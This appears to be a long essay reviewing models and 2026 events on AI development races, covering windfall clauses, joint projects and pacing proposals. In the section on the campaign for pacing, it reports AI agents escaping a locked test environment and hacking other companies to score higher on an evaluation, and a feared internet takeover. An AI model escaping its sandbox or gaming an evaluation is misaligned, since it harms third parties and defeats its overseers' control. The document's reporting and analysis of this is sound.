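Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with four historical cases. In the missile race, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". If the aim was to discourage the Americans, it failed, and by 1965 they had built more than 1,000 missiles. By contrast, most states openly lag far behind the nuclear powers and don't try to catch up. The space race shows what can happen when close rivals reveal their progress. President Eisenhower had not made speed a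 priority for the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then tried and failed to launch a satellite in December, and succeeded the following month. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without provoking its rivals into a race. These cases are little test of the model, because there is only one for each situation.

Luck may also matter less as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty was much smaller, and the American government could forecast when a bomb would be ready. It greatly increased its spending and became more secretive. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore favour openness early in a race and warn that openness can be dangerous near the end. They add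 that hype about rapid, certain progress can increase the risk, because it makes cutting corners look more useful than it is.

Friendlier developers have less reason to sprint on discovering that they are level, unless each also thinks the other is careless.

### A race in the laboratory

People may also race because they are reacting to each other, whatever they believe about the danger. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, 44% of whom were South African. Participants played in pairs, with each player representing a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

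In each round, players earned 1 unit each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Whoever had gone furthest at the end won another 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

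The danger made less difference than one might expect:

| Maximum risk of a setback | Share of unsafe choices | Expected earnings if both are always safe | Expected earnings if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

In the planned comparison, the 60% and 90% groups were unsafe about equally often (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations). The 10% group was unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. But Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. People's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their choices either.

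The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. In a model without interactions between the predictors, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. For a player who would otherwise choose unsafely half the time, that means choosing unsafely about 70% of the time.

The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). In the model without interactions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe.

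The game supports the modest claim that one player's haste can lead another to hurry even when hurrying is dangerous. It is weak evidence about AI developers, who have far more at stake, more time to think and many ways to communicate. Players could also escape a setback by losing, which nobody can do in a shared catastrophe. In the 10% group, two players who were always unsafe did slightly better than two who were always safe. The game can't show whether shared values would have slowed the players down, because Fernández Domingos and Han didn't vary how much they cared about each other.

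### Why shared values still help

Developers who want the same outcome do better if they all have accurate beliefs, so they have a reason to share their evidence. Suppose A and B, who put the risk at 20% and 5%, compare what they know and both settle on 12.5%. That is above the 10% threshold, so both now want to pause. If they had started from 12% and 2%, they might have settled on 7% and agreed to build. Pooling evidence doesn't always favour caution, but it reduces the chance that the most optimistic developer decides for everyone.

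Hostility would undermine this exchange. If B wanted to win at A's expense, it could exaggerate the danger, wait for A to slow down and then build the AI itself. Knowing this, A would discount even B's honest warnings. If the two have the same values and beliefs, B gains nothing by misleading A, because A's mistakes hurt both equally.

Friendly developers also have more reason to share safety methods. In the careful-and-hasty table above, A thought B was 20 percentage points less safe, and A could expect at most 0.81 by racing. If sharing its methods raised B's safety to A's own level, A could expect 0.90 and would no longer have a reason to race. A developer with an enmity of 1 would gain nothing from making B's victory safer.

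But developers may share all their evidence and still disagree. Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same probabilities and know each other's conclusions cannot disagree. Bostrom and colleagues point out that real people may not start from the same probabilities. Two developers could have identical goals and see the same test results, yet expect different things from an AI more capable than any they have tested.

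A well-meaning developer might then be tempted to lie for the common good. Suppose A puts the risk at 20%, and B puts it at 5% but gives A's opinion a quarter of the weight in its final estimate. If A is honest, B arrives at about 9% and builds. If A claims that the risk is 40%, B arrives at about 14% and pauses, which A believes is better for both of them. B may expect this and discount what A says, much as it would with a hostile rival. A would do better to offer evidence that B can check, such as a test that B can repeat on its own AI.

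## Giving rivals a stake in each other's success

Evidence that a rival can check may settle a disagreement about danger, but it won't change what the rival wants. If developers A and B want different futures, A can still make its own win less bad for B by promising B something in return. B then has less reason to rush, even if its opinion of A hasn't improved.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* lists five things that help companies cooperate: trust, large gains if everyone cooperates, large losses if nobody does, little to lose from cooperating alone, and little to gain from being the only one not to cooperate. A stake in a rival's success helps bring about the last two. In the careful-and-hasty example, bitter rivals scored each other's wins at 10 and both were hasty. A contract that raised that score to 80 at little expense to the winner would make both careful, as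 friendship would.

### Sharing extreme profits

Under a windfall clause, an AI firm promises to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes rates that work like an income tax. A firm would give nothing from profits up to 0.1% of the world's output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of the rest. A firm that earned $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion. The proposal's main aim was to spread the benefits of AI, for example to people who lose their jobs to it.

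*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* asks whether such a promise would also make the race safer, by adding it to the 2013 racing model. Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Let d be "donation enmity", which measures how much worse it is for a developer that the money goes to the chosen causes instead of to itself. If d is 0, a donation is as good as keeping the money, and if d is 1, it is as bad as a catastrophe. When the winner's AI stays under control, the winner gets

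1 − τd,

and a loser gets

(1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d).

The gap between them is (1 − τ)e, so it shrinks as the pledge grows and disappears when the winner gives everything away. Developers then behave as if their enmity were

(1 − τ)e/(1 − τd).

Take the paper's standard case of two developers with e = 0.5 and µ = 2, who will know each other's capabilities during the race. The risk of catastrophe is

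1 − µ/(3e) + (µ − e)³/(3eµ²),

which comes to 22.9% without a clause. Each developer's expected payoff, before anyone knows who is ahead, is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe multiplied by the average of the winner's and the loser's payoffs. That is 0.771 × 0.75 = 0.58. The table shows what happens if they pledge money to causes with a donation enmity of 0.2.

| Share pledged | Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff | Effective enmity | Risk of catastrophe | Expected payoff |
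|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.9% | 0.58 |
| Half | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 13.2% | 0.67 |
| All | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

Both developers do best if they pledge to give everything away, because they value the extra safety more than the money. A full pledge guarantees each of them 1 − d, so they should sign if d is below 1 − 0.58 = 0.42.

This limit is higher when the race is more dangerous. If enmity is 1, the risk without a clause is 42% and the developers should sign if d is below 0.71. If enmity is 0.1, the risk is only 5% and they should sign only if d is below about 0.1, meaning they like the causes nearly as much as the money. With five developers and an enmity of 0.5, the limit is 0.67, so they should sign even if they would rather a rival kept the prize than see it go to the causes. A windfall clause can therefore substitute for shared values where they are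 most lacking. The rivals don't have to approve of each other, but they need a cause that none of them finds nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

The rates that O'Keefe and colleagues propose are far lower than the pledges in the table. The firm with $5 trillion would give away less than 10% of its profits, and a pledge of that size would lower the risk in the example only from 22.9% to about 21%. Even a firm whose profits equalled world output would owe less than half of them. The model also assumes that the winner can hand over the prize. That is reasonable for profits, but a developer that races mainly for the glory of being first, or for the power to shape the future, can't donate that glory or power.

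When each developer knows only its own capability, some risk can remain even at very low enmity, so a full pledge wouldn't guarantee safety.

Developers might also refuse to sign and hope to benefit from everyone else's promises. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* therefore suggests that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. Nobody can then gain by staying out, but a single developer that dislikes the causes can block the arrangement.

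The choice of causes could even make the race worse. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* points out that if the winner's managers choose where the money goes, the clause gives them a huge fund for their own political projects. Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a company that must donate half of its profits. The executive's personal share falls from 10% to 5% of the profits, but they gain control over the half that goes to charity. A rival with opposite politics would then have more reason to beat them. The post proposes that all firms name the same beneficiaries in advance, such as everyone in the world in equal shares. The model already assumes something like this, since winner and loser value the donations equally.

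### Whether the winner would pay

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* argues that a developer would rarely want to abandon its pledge on learning that it is ahead. In the paper's example, a leader with a capability lead of 0.25 would choose a safety level of only 0.5 without the clause and could expect a payoff of 0.5. With a full pledge, it could expect 0.8. Renegotiating the pledge down to 56% would raise its payoff to 0.89 and still be enough for total safety.

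However, the paper's formulas imply that a leader with a lead of more than 0.4 would prefer to have no clause, which is the case in 64% of races with these numbers. The clause is most likely to collapse in these races, but it also matters least there, because such a leader would choose a safety level of at least 0.8 without it.

In *The Windfall Clause*, a longer report on the same proposal, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worry more about firms that haven't signed yet. A firm with little chance of enormous profits gives up little by promising to share them. In the 2019 paper, a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060 faced an expected cost of about $650 million in today's terms, about 60% more than the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015. The promise becomes more expensive as the profits become more likely. The racing model's result is more hopeful because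 it counts the safety each firm gains when its rivals sign. A firm that doesn't believe in the danger wouldn't count that gain.

The most serious objection is that the clause might be hard to enforce after the race. The 2020 report acknowledges that a firm that owed money under the clause would be one of the most powerful agents in the world. It could hire the best lawyers, find loopholes, or bribe or threaten judges. The report suggests that the contract could name courts with wide reach and a good record of enforcement, make the firm pay the other side's legal fees, and give the recipients of the money part ownership of the firm. The contract could also give the recipients access to any AI that would help the firm in court.

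Jan Leike, an AI researcher, doubted that lawyers with a budget of perhaps $10 million could write a clause today that would hold up against a firm willing to spend trillions to escape it. Paolo Bova, a co-author of the racing paper, replied that AI powerful enough to make a firm that rich would probably make governments and other companies much richer too. Another reader thought that extra spending on lawyers would eventually stop helping, since a case also depends on the evidence and the judge. The choice of law also matters. According to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, English courts would probably award too little compensation for a breach, which could make the promise practically unenforceable.

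These replies are persuasive if the winner is merely very rich, but they fail if its AI could defeat any government that tried to enforce a judgment. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that their clause can't preserve the rule of law by itself. Without enforcement, the losers would depend on the winner's honesty, the kind of goodwill the clause was supposed to replace.

Partial trust would still help. If the developers in the example pledged everything but saw only a 50% chance that the winner would honor the pledge, they would expect to receive the same amount as from a reliable pledge of half. The risk would be 13.2%, compared with 0 under full trust.

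Developers could instead give rivals a stake before anyone wins. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that the companies building AI as capable as people should have shareholders from many countries. Investors in a rival's country would then gain from a company's success without waiting for a donation. Taking back shares would be harder for the company than breaking a promise, but shares also lose their value if the winner can ignore property rights.

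### Joint projects and mergers

If rivals built the AI together, none of them would have to lose. Suppose the bitter rivals, who could each expect 44 from a hasty race, merged and split the resources equally between their goals. If half the resources are worth half the prize, each could expect 55, and neither would have to race the other. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that closer collaboration can give each lab an interest in the others' commitment to safety.

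Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, compares a joint AI with a looser arrangement where developers keep their own systems but make them compatible. Torges is mainly concerned with what happens after the race, when several powerful AIs might fight each other even though each does what its developer wants. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, for example, both governments came close to nuclear war even though both would have regarded it as a catastrophe. Two AIs could fail to reach a deal because they had learned different ideas of a fair offer, or because one mistook the other's threat for a bluff. Their developers could reduce this danger by training them in similar environments or giving them the same rules for negotiation.

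A single joint AI would remove the need for AIs to bargain with each other. Torges also thinks that it would be harder for developers to back out of and would end the race between them. It therefore seems better for everyone else. The developers themselves might still prefer separate systems, because a joint one is more trouble to run. Two teams that used to compete would need shared management, a way to settle disputes and an agreement about who owns what. By contrast, an agreement to make separate systems compatible largely enforces itself, since a developer that breaks it exposes its own AI to conflict.

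History seems to support this prediction. Torges knows of no case in which rivals merged or built one system instead of several to solve a coordination problem. European countries built the CERN physics laboratory together because none could afford it alone, and Britain and France shared the expense of Concorde. Companies that need their products to work together usually agree on a technical standard. Each additional developer also makes a joint project harder to manage, while adding a party to a standard causes little difficulty. Torges still expects strong reasons for a joint system if only a few companies are involved and they understand the stakes.

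The self-enforcing agreement doesn't do much to slow the race, though. A developer loses by making its AI incompatible with its rival's, but it can still gain by testing for a month instead of a year. Rivals who settle for compatible systems might avoid a war between their AIs but still rush as much as before.

Mergers also face legal and political obstacles. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that American antitrust law may deter labs from testing systems together and pooling resources, even when this would clearly do good. Competition law exists partly to stop a few firms from gaining too much power, and the same worry applies to a joint project between states. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours an international project, which could leave more time for safety if it had no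 serious competitors, but notes that centralised development could lead to abuse of power. A project run by a group of allies would be easier to set up than one run by the United Nations, but it would be less likely to include China, and leaving China out could cause the race the project was meant to prevent.

### AIs that serve both sides' goals

Developers could also stay separate and each promise that, if they win, their AI will serve the loser's goals as well as their own. If a developer considers only what its act will cause from now on, it has no reason to share after winning, because the loser can no longer do anything for it. One version of this proposal relies instead on logical decision theory, under which a developer follows the general way of deciding that gives the best results, including its effect on anyone who can predict it. Suppose developer B will slow down only if it correctly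 predicts that developer A would share. A then benefits from being a developer that shares, so under this theory A should keep its word even after it has won.

Under the proposal, both developers slow down, and the winner tells its AI to serve a mix of both sides' goals. The loser's weight in that mix depends on how likely it was to win with an AI under its control, and on how likely it was to have kept the same promise. The winner's AI estimates this by investigating what the loser would have done. The argument is that nobody could fool a superintelligence about this, so a developer can earn a share of its rival's win only by actually slowing down and being ready to share.

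Each side therefore has to verify that the other slowed down and would have shared if it had won. It also needs to know that its own AI will carry out the instruction. The superintelligence arrives only after the race, and only the winner has it, so B has to decide whether to slow down without a superintelligence to help it judge A's intentions. If A only pretends to follow the theory, B will find out too late. A developer that is certain it can control its AI at any speed also has no reason to slow down, since it doesn't need a share of anyone else's win.

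The weights create another problem. Suppose the bitter rivals in the careful-and-hasty example want as much as possible, so that half of the resources are worth half as much to them as all of the resources. The table shows what A can expect under three rules, assuming the winner always follows the rule.

| A's choice | B's choice | Winner keeps everything | Shares match each side's chance of a safe win | Equal shares |
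|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Hasty | Careful | 62.5 | 62.5 | 47 |
| Careful | Hasty | 31 | 31 | 47 |
| Hasty | Hasty | 44 | 44 | 44 |

If each developer's share matches its chance of winning, A gets a larger share by being hasty, and its expected payoffs are the same as without sharing. Equal shares would make both developers careful, because neither could gain by being first. But something would have to force a hasty winner to share equally. The proposal only lets the winner withhold a share from a loser that raced. A can still expect 62.5 if it races, keeps everything when it wins and gets nothing when B wins.

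The promise works better if each side has diminishing returns, or if their goals fit together. Suppose each values an equal split at 80. If both are careful and willing to share, each can expect 80, more than the 62.5 that A could expect from racing alone and giving up its share. But if A expects B to race and keep everything, A should race too. The promise has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so it still requires some trust.

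Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives an example of compatible goals. Environmentalists who want to preserve nature could look after the Earth, while utilitarians who want to spread joy could have the distant galaxies, and both would get most of what they want. A post on *value handshakes* describes the same kind of bargain between two hypothetical AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks. If their chances of winning a war were 60% and 40%, they could replace themselves with a single AI that pursued both goals in that proportion. It could use each material for whatever it suited best and would be stronger against a third party. Tomasik (2013) argues more generally in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents with different values can expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until the winner takes everything.

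Forethought adds that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable and negotiation very easy. This would help the people who survive the transition to superintelligence bargain over the future. But rival developers need a contract they can trust before either has a superintelligence, while they still rely on human lawyers and inspectors.

### Agreeing on what to avoid and what to build

A pause requires developers to agree only on what to avoid. Two governments that despise each other's ideals can both refuse to build an AI that might kill everyone, if both fear it. But a windfall clause, a joint project or an AI with mixed goals requires developers to agree on who will benefit or what the AI will do, so they need either shared aims or a bargain.

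In an online discussion, one participant argued that almost any future under a controlled superintelligence would please almost everybody, so the people racing towards disaster were confused about their own interests. Another agreed that everybody could cooperate to prevent extinction, since hardly anyone wants it, but denied that people could cooperate to build a utopia, because most utopias in history would have been "death or a hellscape for most other people". This participant trusted neither an American company nor a democratic vote to choose the AI's goals. They wanted an international ban on such AI, and slower ways of increasing human intelligence, so that people could settle their differences gradually.

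The second view may be too pessimistic about people, given how much their stated values overlap. A ban's great advantage is that rivals can agree to it without settling that question. But they must all fear superintelligence, and a third participant doubted that governments do. A government that thinks it can control a superintelligence may hear that one could topple its enemies within hours and decide to get one first.

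Where developers do have to bargain, they may fail to reach a deal even if they all want one. Torges compares them to two people who would rather go to a concert together than alone, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If each holds out for their favourite, they may both end up alone. Torges thinks today's developers could reach a deal more easily than future AIs could, because they know so little about which terms would favour them. They can see that a conflict would be terrible, but they can't tell whether a particular agreement would give them 40% or 60% of the benefits.

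Developers should negotiate early over what to build, because by the time they are ready to build it, they might know much more about who would gain from which terms and find it harder to agree. A permanent ban would make this negotiation unnecessary, but a pause that lasts only until AI is safe would postpone it.

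## What developers and governments have said and done

By the autumn of 2026, rival developers and their governments were negotiating in public, mostly about how fast to build powerful AI and very little about whose goals it should serve. The reasons they gave for racing or holding back mostly concern four factors from the earlier models: the gain from winning (W), the harm of a rival's win (L), the chance of a catastrophe (q), and doubt that the rival will also hold back (distrust). Closer values would directly change only the harm of a rival's win, though they might also make a rival easier to trust. Developers who are racing mainly for the other reasons could share all their values and still race.

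Public statements are weak evidence of what developers and governments want. The head of an AI company is speaking to investors, regulators and possible recruits as well as the public, and a government that expects to negotiate may want to seem more ready to race than it is. A statement is better evidence if the speaker gives something up to act on it.

### The campaign for pacing

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its model training. Altman had been a leading advocate of fast development, but he later said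 developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a one-sentence letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to back international work on tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Willison (2026) reports that it had 1,324 signatures by early August. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* lists Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers.

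*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) makes clear that the signers of the open letter were asking for the means to slow down if it ever becomes necessary. Somebody who wants to race this year can sign such a letter in good conscience. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company but expected the need for pacing to arise "at some point in the future", according to its statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

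In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the time had come for a slowdown. One reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over the whole internet. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

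He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, responded favourably. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, did too.

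*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law that would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei still opposes stopping altogether because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Only the first reason concerns a rival winning. The benefits he has in mind include cures for most major diseases, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Such cures would reach patients whichever company found them, so they are a reason to hurry but not to come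 first.

Amodei also thinks developers can make the risk of disaster very small by taking care, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. His view fits the stag hunt, where q is given, less well than the earlier models where developers choose how careful to be. If he is right, pacing could achieve most of what a pause would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism instead of arguing for it. This gap matters because someone who thinks that even careful companies would probably lose control has reason to want a pause.

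### What the companies have promised

The companies have endorsed more than they have committed to. On 29 September six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord asks for four levels of checks on the companies, with roles for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. In November several companies also signed the Paris Call, an international declaration on AI safety.

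The table covers five of the six signers of the accord. The sixth, Nvidia, mainly makes chips.

| Company | Endorsed | Committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The July letter (signed by Amodei); limits on speed set by companies and governments together | Employee-like access for outside evaluators; first steps towards Amodei's November proposals; the accord; the Paris Call |
| OpenAI | The July letter; the September call (Altman) | Outside assessors working within an agreed scope; the accord; the Paris Call |
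| Google | The September call (Hassabis) | The accord |
| xAI | The September call (Musk) | The accord |
| Meta | Nothing as a company, though some employees signed the July letter | The accord |

Most of the endorsements concern the speed of AI development, but most of the commitments are to allow outside scrutiny. In September, the only unilateral commitment Amodei made for Anthropic was to admit evaluators, and the company has since begun working with them. He describes its later voluntary measures as first steps that it hopes to formalise.

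Outside evaluators could make a slowdown easier to agree on. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep to a slower pace only if they detect each other's secret racing soon enough, or if the danger is very great. But reports from OpenAI's assessors may not reach a rival soon enough to help, because OpenAI reserves the right to redact confidential information and to ask for delays in publication (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

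Meanwhile the companies kept racing, and on the day of the accord OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent, capable and independent. Basu also reports that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies selling shares have to disclose risks and tend to list every one they can think of, so the warning doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. The valuation is better evidence of how much a company has to gain from winning.

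Musk backed a 2023 call for a six-month halt to AI development, according to Dawn, yet he owns an AI company. He and the others may be insincere, but a sincere player in a stag hunt who expects the others to race will also race while asking everyone to slow down. The same article reports that the government put Anthropic on a national security blacklist for refusing to let the American armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This is fairly good evidence of what Anthropic wants AI not to do, but much weaker evidence that the company would give up its place in the race.

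### Whether pacing serves the leaders

Karpf asks why the public should trust Amodei to set the pace when his company is winning. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had told investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the November proposals "regulatory capture". Some in China had similar suspicions. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that in June Anthropic called on the major laboratories to slow down or pause, days after it had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion.

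In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leading state can prefer a mutual pause even when its enmity is fairly high, because it will probably win anyway, while the state behind would rather race. A company in the lead might therefore call for pacing whatever its values. Amodei argues that developers would lose no commercial advantage by coordinating their pace.

But this can't explain why Altman and Musk welcomed the idea, since Karpf describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI. Perhaps they were sincere, or perhaps agreeing required little of them. Who benefits from a rule also depends on its details. A rule that made it expensive to enter the market would protect the leaders. A waiting period before a much stronger model is allowed to help build its successor would apply first to the developer with that model, and might let others catch up. Even if Anthropic would profit from a rule, the rule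 could make everyone safer.

Sacks raised another objection in August, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". So an American official was worried about a few American companies controlling AI, which shows that people in the same country can also fear each other's success.

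### America and China

The best-known case for an American lead is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and feared what the Chinese government would do with that advantage. He also thought a comfortable lead would give the United States time to make its AI safe and let it offer China a deal from a position of strength. In July 2025 the Trump administration embraced the race without adopting his caution. Its action plan stated that the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

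By late 2026 the American position had softened, but not consistently. Trump said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). If his condition about China was sincere, it fits a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. But a government that merely wanted its rival to stop first might say the same thing. Sacks wrote in August that regulation would handicap the United States because China "will not adopt the same constraints".

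In the Chinese text of his September speech at the White House, *习近平在白宫欢迎仪式上的致辞* (Xi, 2026), China's president, Xi Jinping, said that China and the United States had the ability and responsibility to ensure that AI always remains under human control and benefits the people. He also said they should compete like runners chasing each other in a race, not like gladiators in a fight that one wins and the other loses. In talks with Trump the same day, he said the two countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, and should draw on their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026).

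Xi's words are evidence that China's government wants AI to remain controllable. But he did not say how likely he thinks a loss of control is, or propose slowing the AI race. He was also a guest on a state visit, and his country would benefit if the United States relaxed its limits on exports of advanced chips. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts his measured tone with Trump's repeated dismissal of the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

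Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American and Chinese versions quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence". Such a channel requires very little goodwill. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, when each hoped the other's political system would fail.

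Many of those who want to slow down still want America to stay ahead. In its two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to chips. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises this attitude and quotes his worry that China is "currently autocratic and operates a high-tech surveillance state". His worry is about what a government would do with power, so the surveys in which Chinese and American people rank values similarly do little to address it.

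### The Paris Call

On 9 November, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Macron of France. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text, which begins by affirming a "shared interest and common responsibility" in safe AI and mentions loss of control among the risks. The developers committed to disclosing their models' known risks and to having ways of shutting models down, even during training. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signers recognised the value of better incident reporting and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

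The official lists of signers differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and says others may still join. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI are on both lists.

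According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. xAI is not named among the signatories or the non-signatories. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

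Similar political values don't explain who signed. Bahrain, whose king appoints the government, joined several liberal democracies, while the United States stayed out. How much each state would give up may explain its decision better. Neither of the two countries leading in AI signed, and most of the states that did have no company close to the leading ones. But this doesn't explain the companies' decisions, since Anthropic and OpenAI signed despite having at least as much to lose as Google and Meta. Perhaps they expected such a vague promise to restrict them very little.

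### Why the leaders have not simply agreed

In April 2026, before the July incident and the campaign that followed, *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026) asked what stops Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk from agreeing to pause. All four say that AI poses a huge danger. They are also rich, powerful and clever, and one of them is a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. Grace thinks that if they really wanted a pause, they could probably persuade the other people they need and work out how to verify it. China's leader would also have to agree, but Grace asks whether he is beyond reason and whether the four have nothing he wants.

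Other writers have suggested several obstacles, including domestic politics, though not in reply to Grace. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was torn over the summer. It publicly defended deregulation as a way to beat China, while officials privately admitted that they couldn't leave AI entirely alone. Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult, so even four willing chief executives might need the government's help. This is a serious obstacle to a formal agreement but a weaker excuse for not asking, since the four could have lobbied together for a legal exemption in April.

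Coordination also depends on verification. Anthropic said in June that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Outside evaluators are a first step toward verification at American companies. The September agreement between the United States and China provides for talks and a channel for incidents, but these are no substitute for inspections.

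Another developer might also keep working during a pause. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, because Musk would never slow down, let alone China. Musk's response to Amodei in September was friendlier than this prediction suggested, although he has not shown that he would slow down. A pause by all four would still leave out Meta and the Chinese companies, and any one of those could block a pause that had to include everyone.

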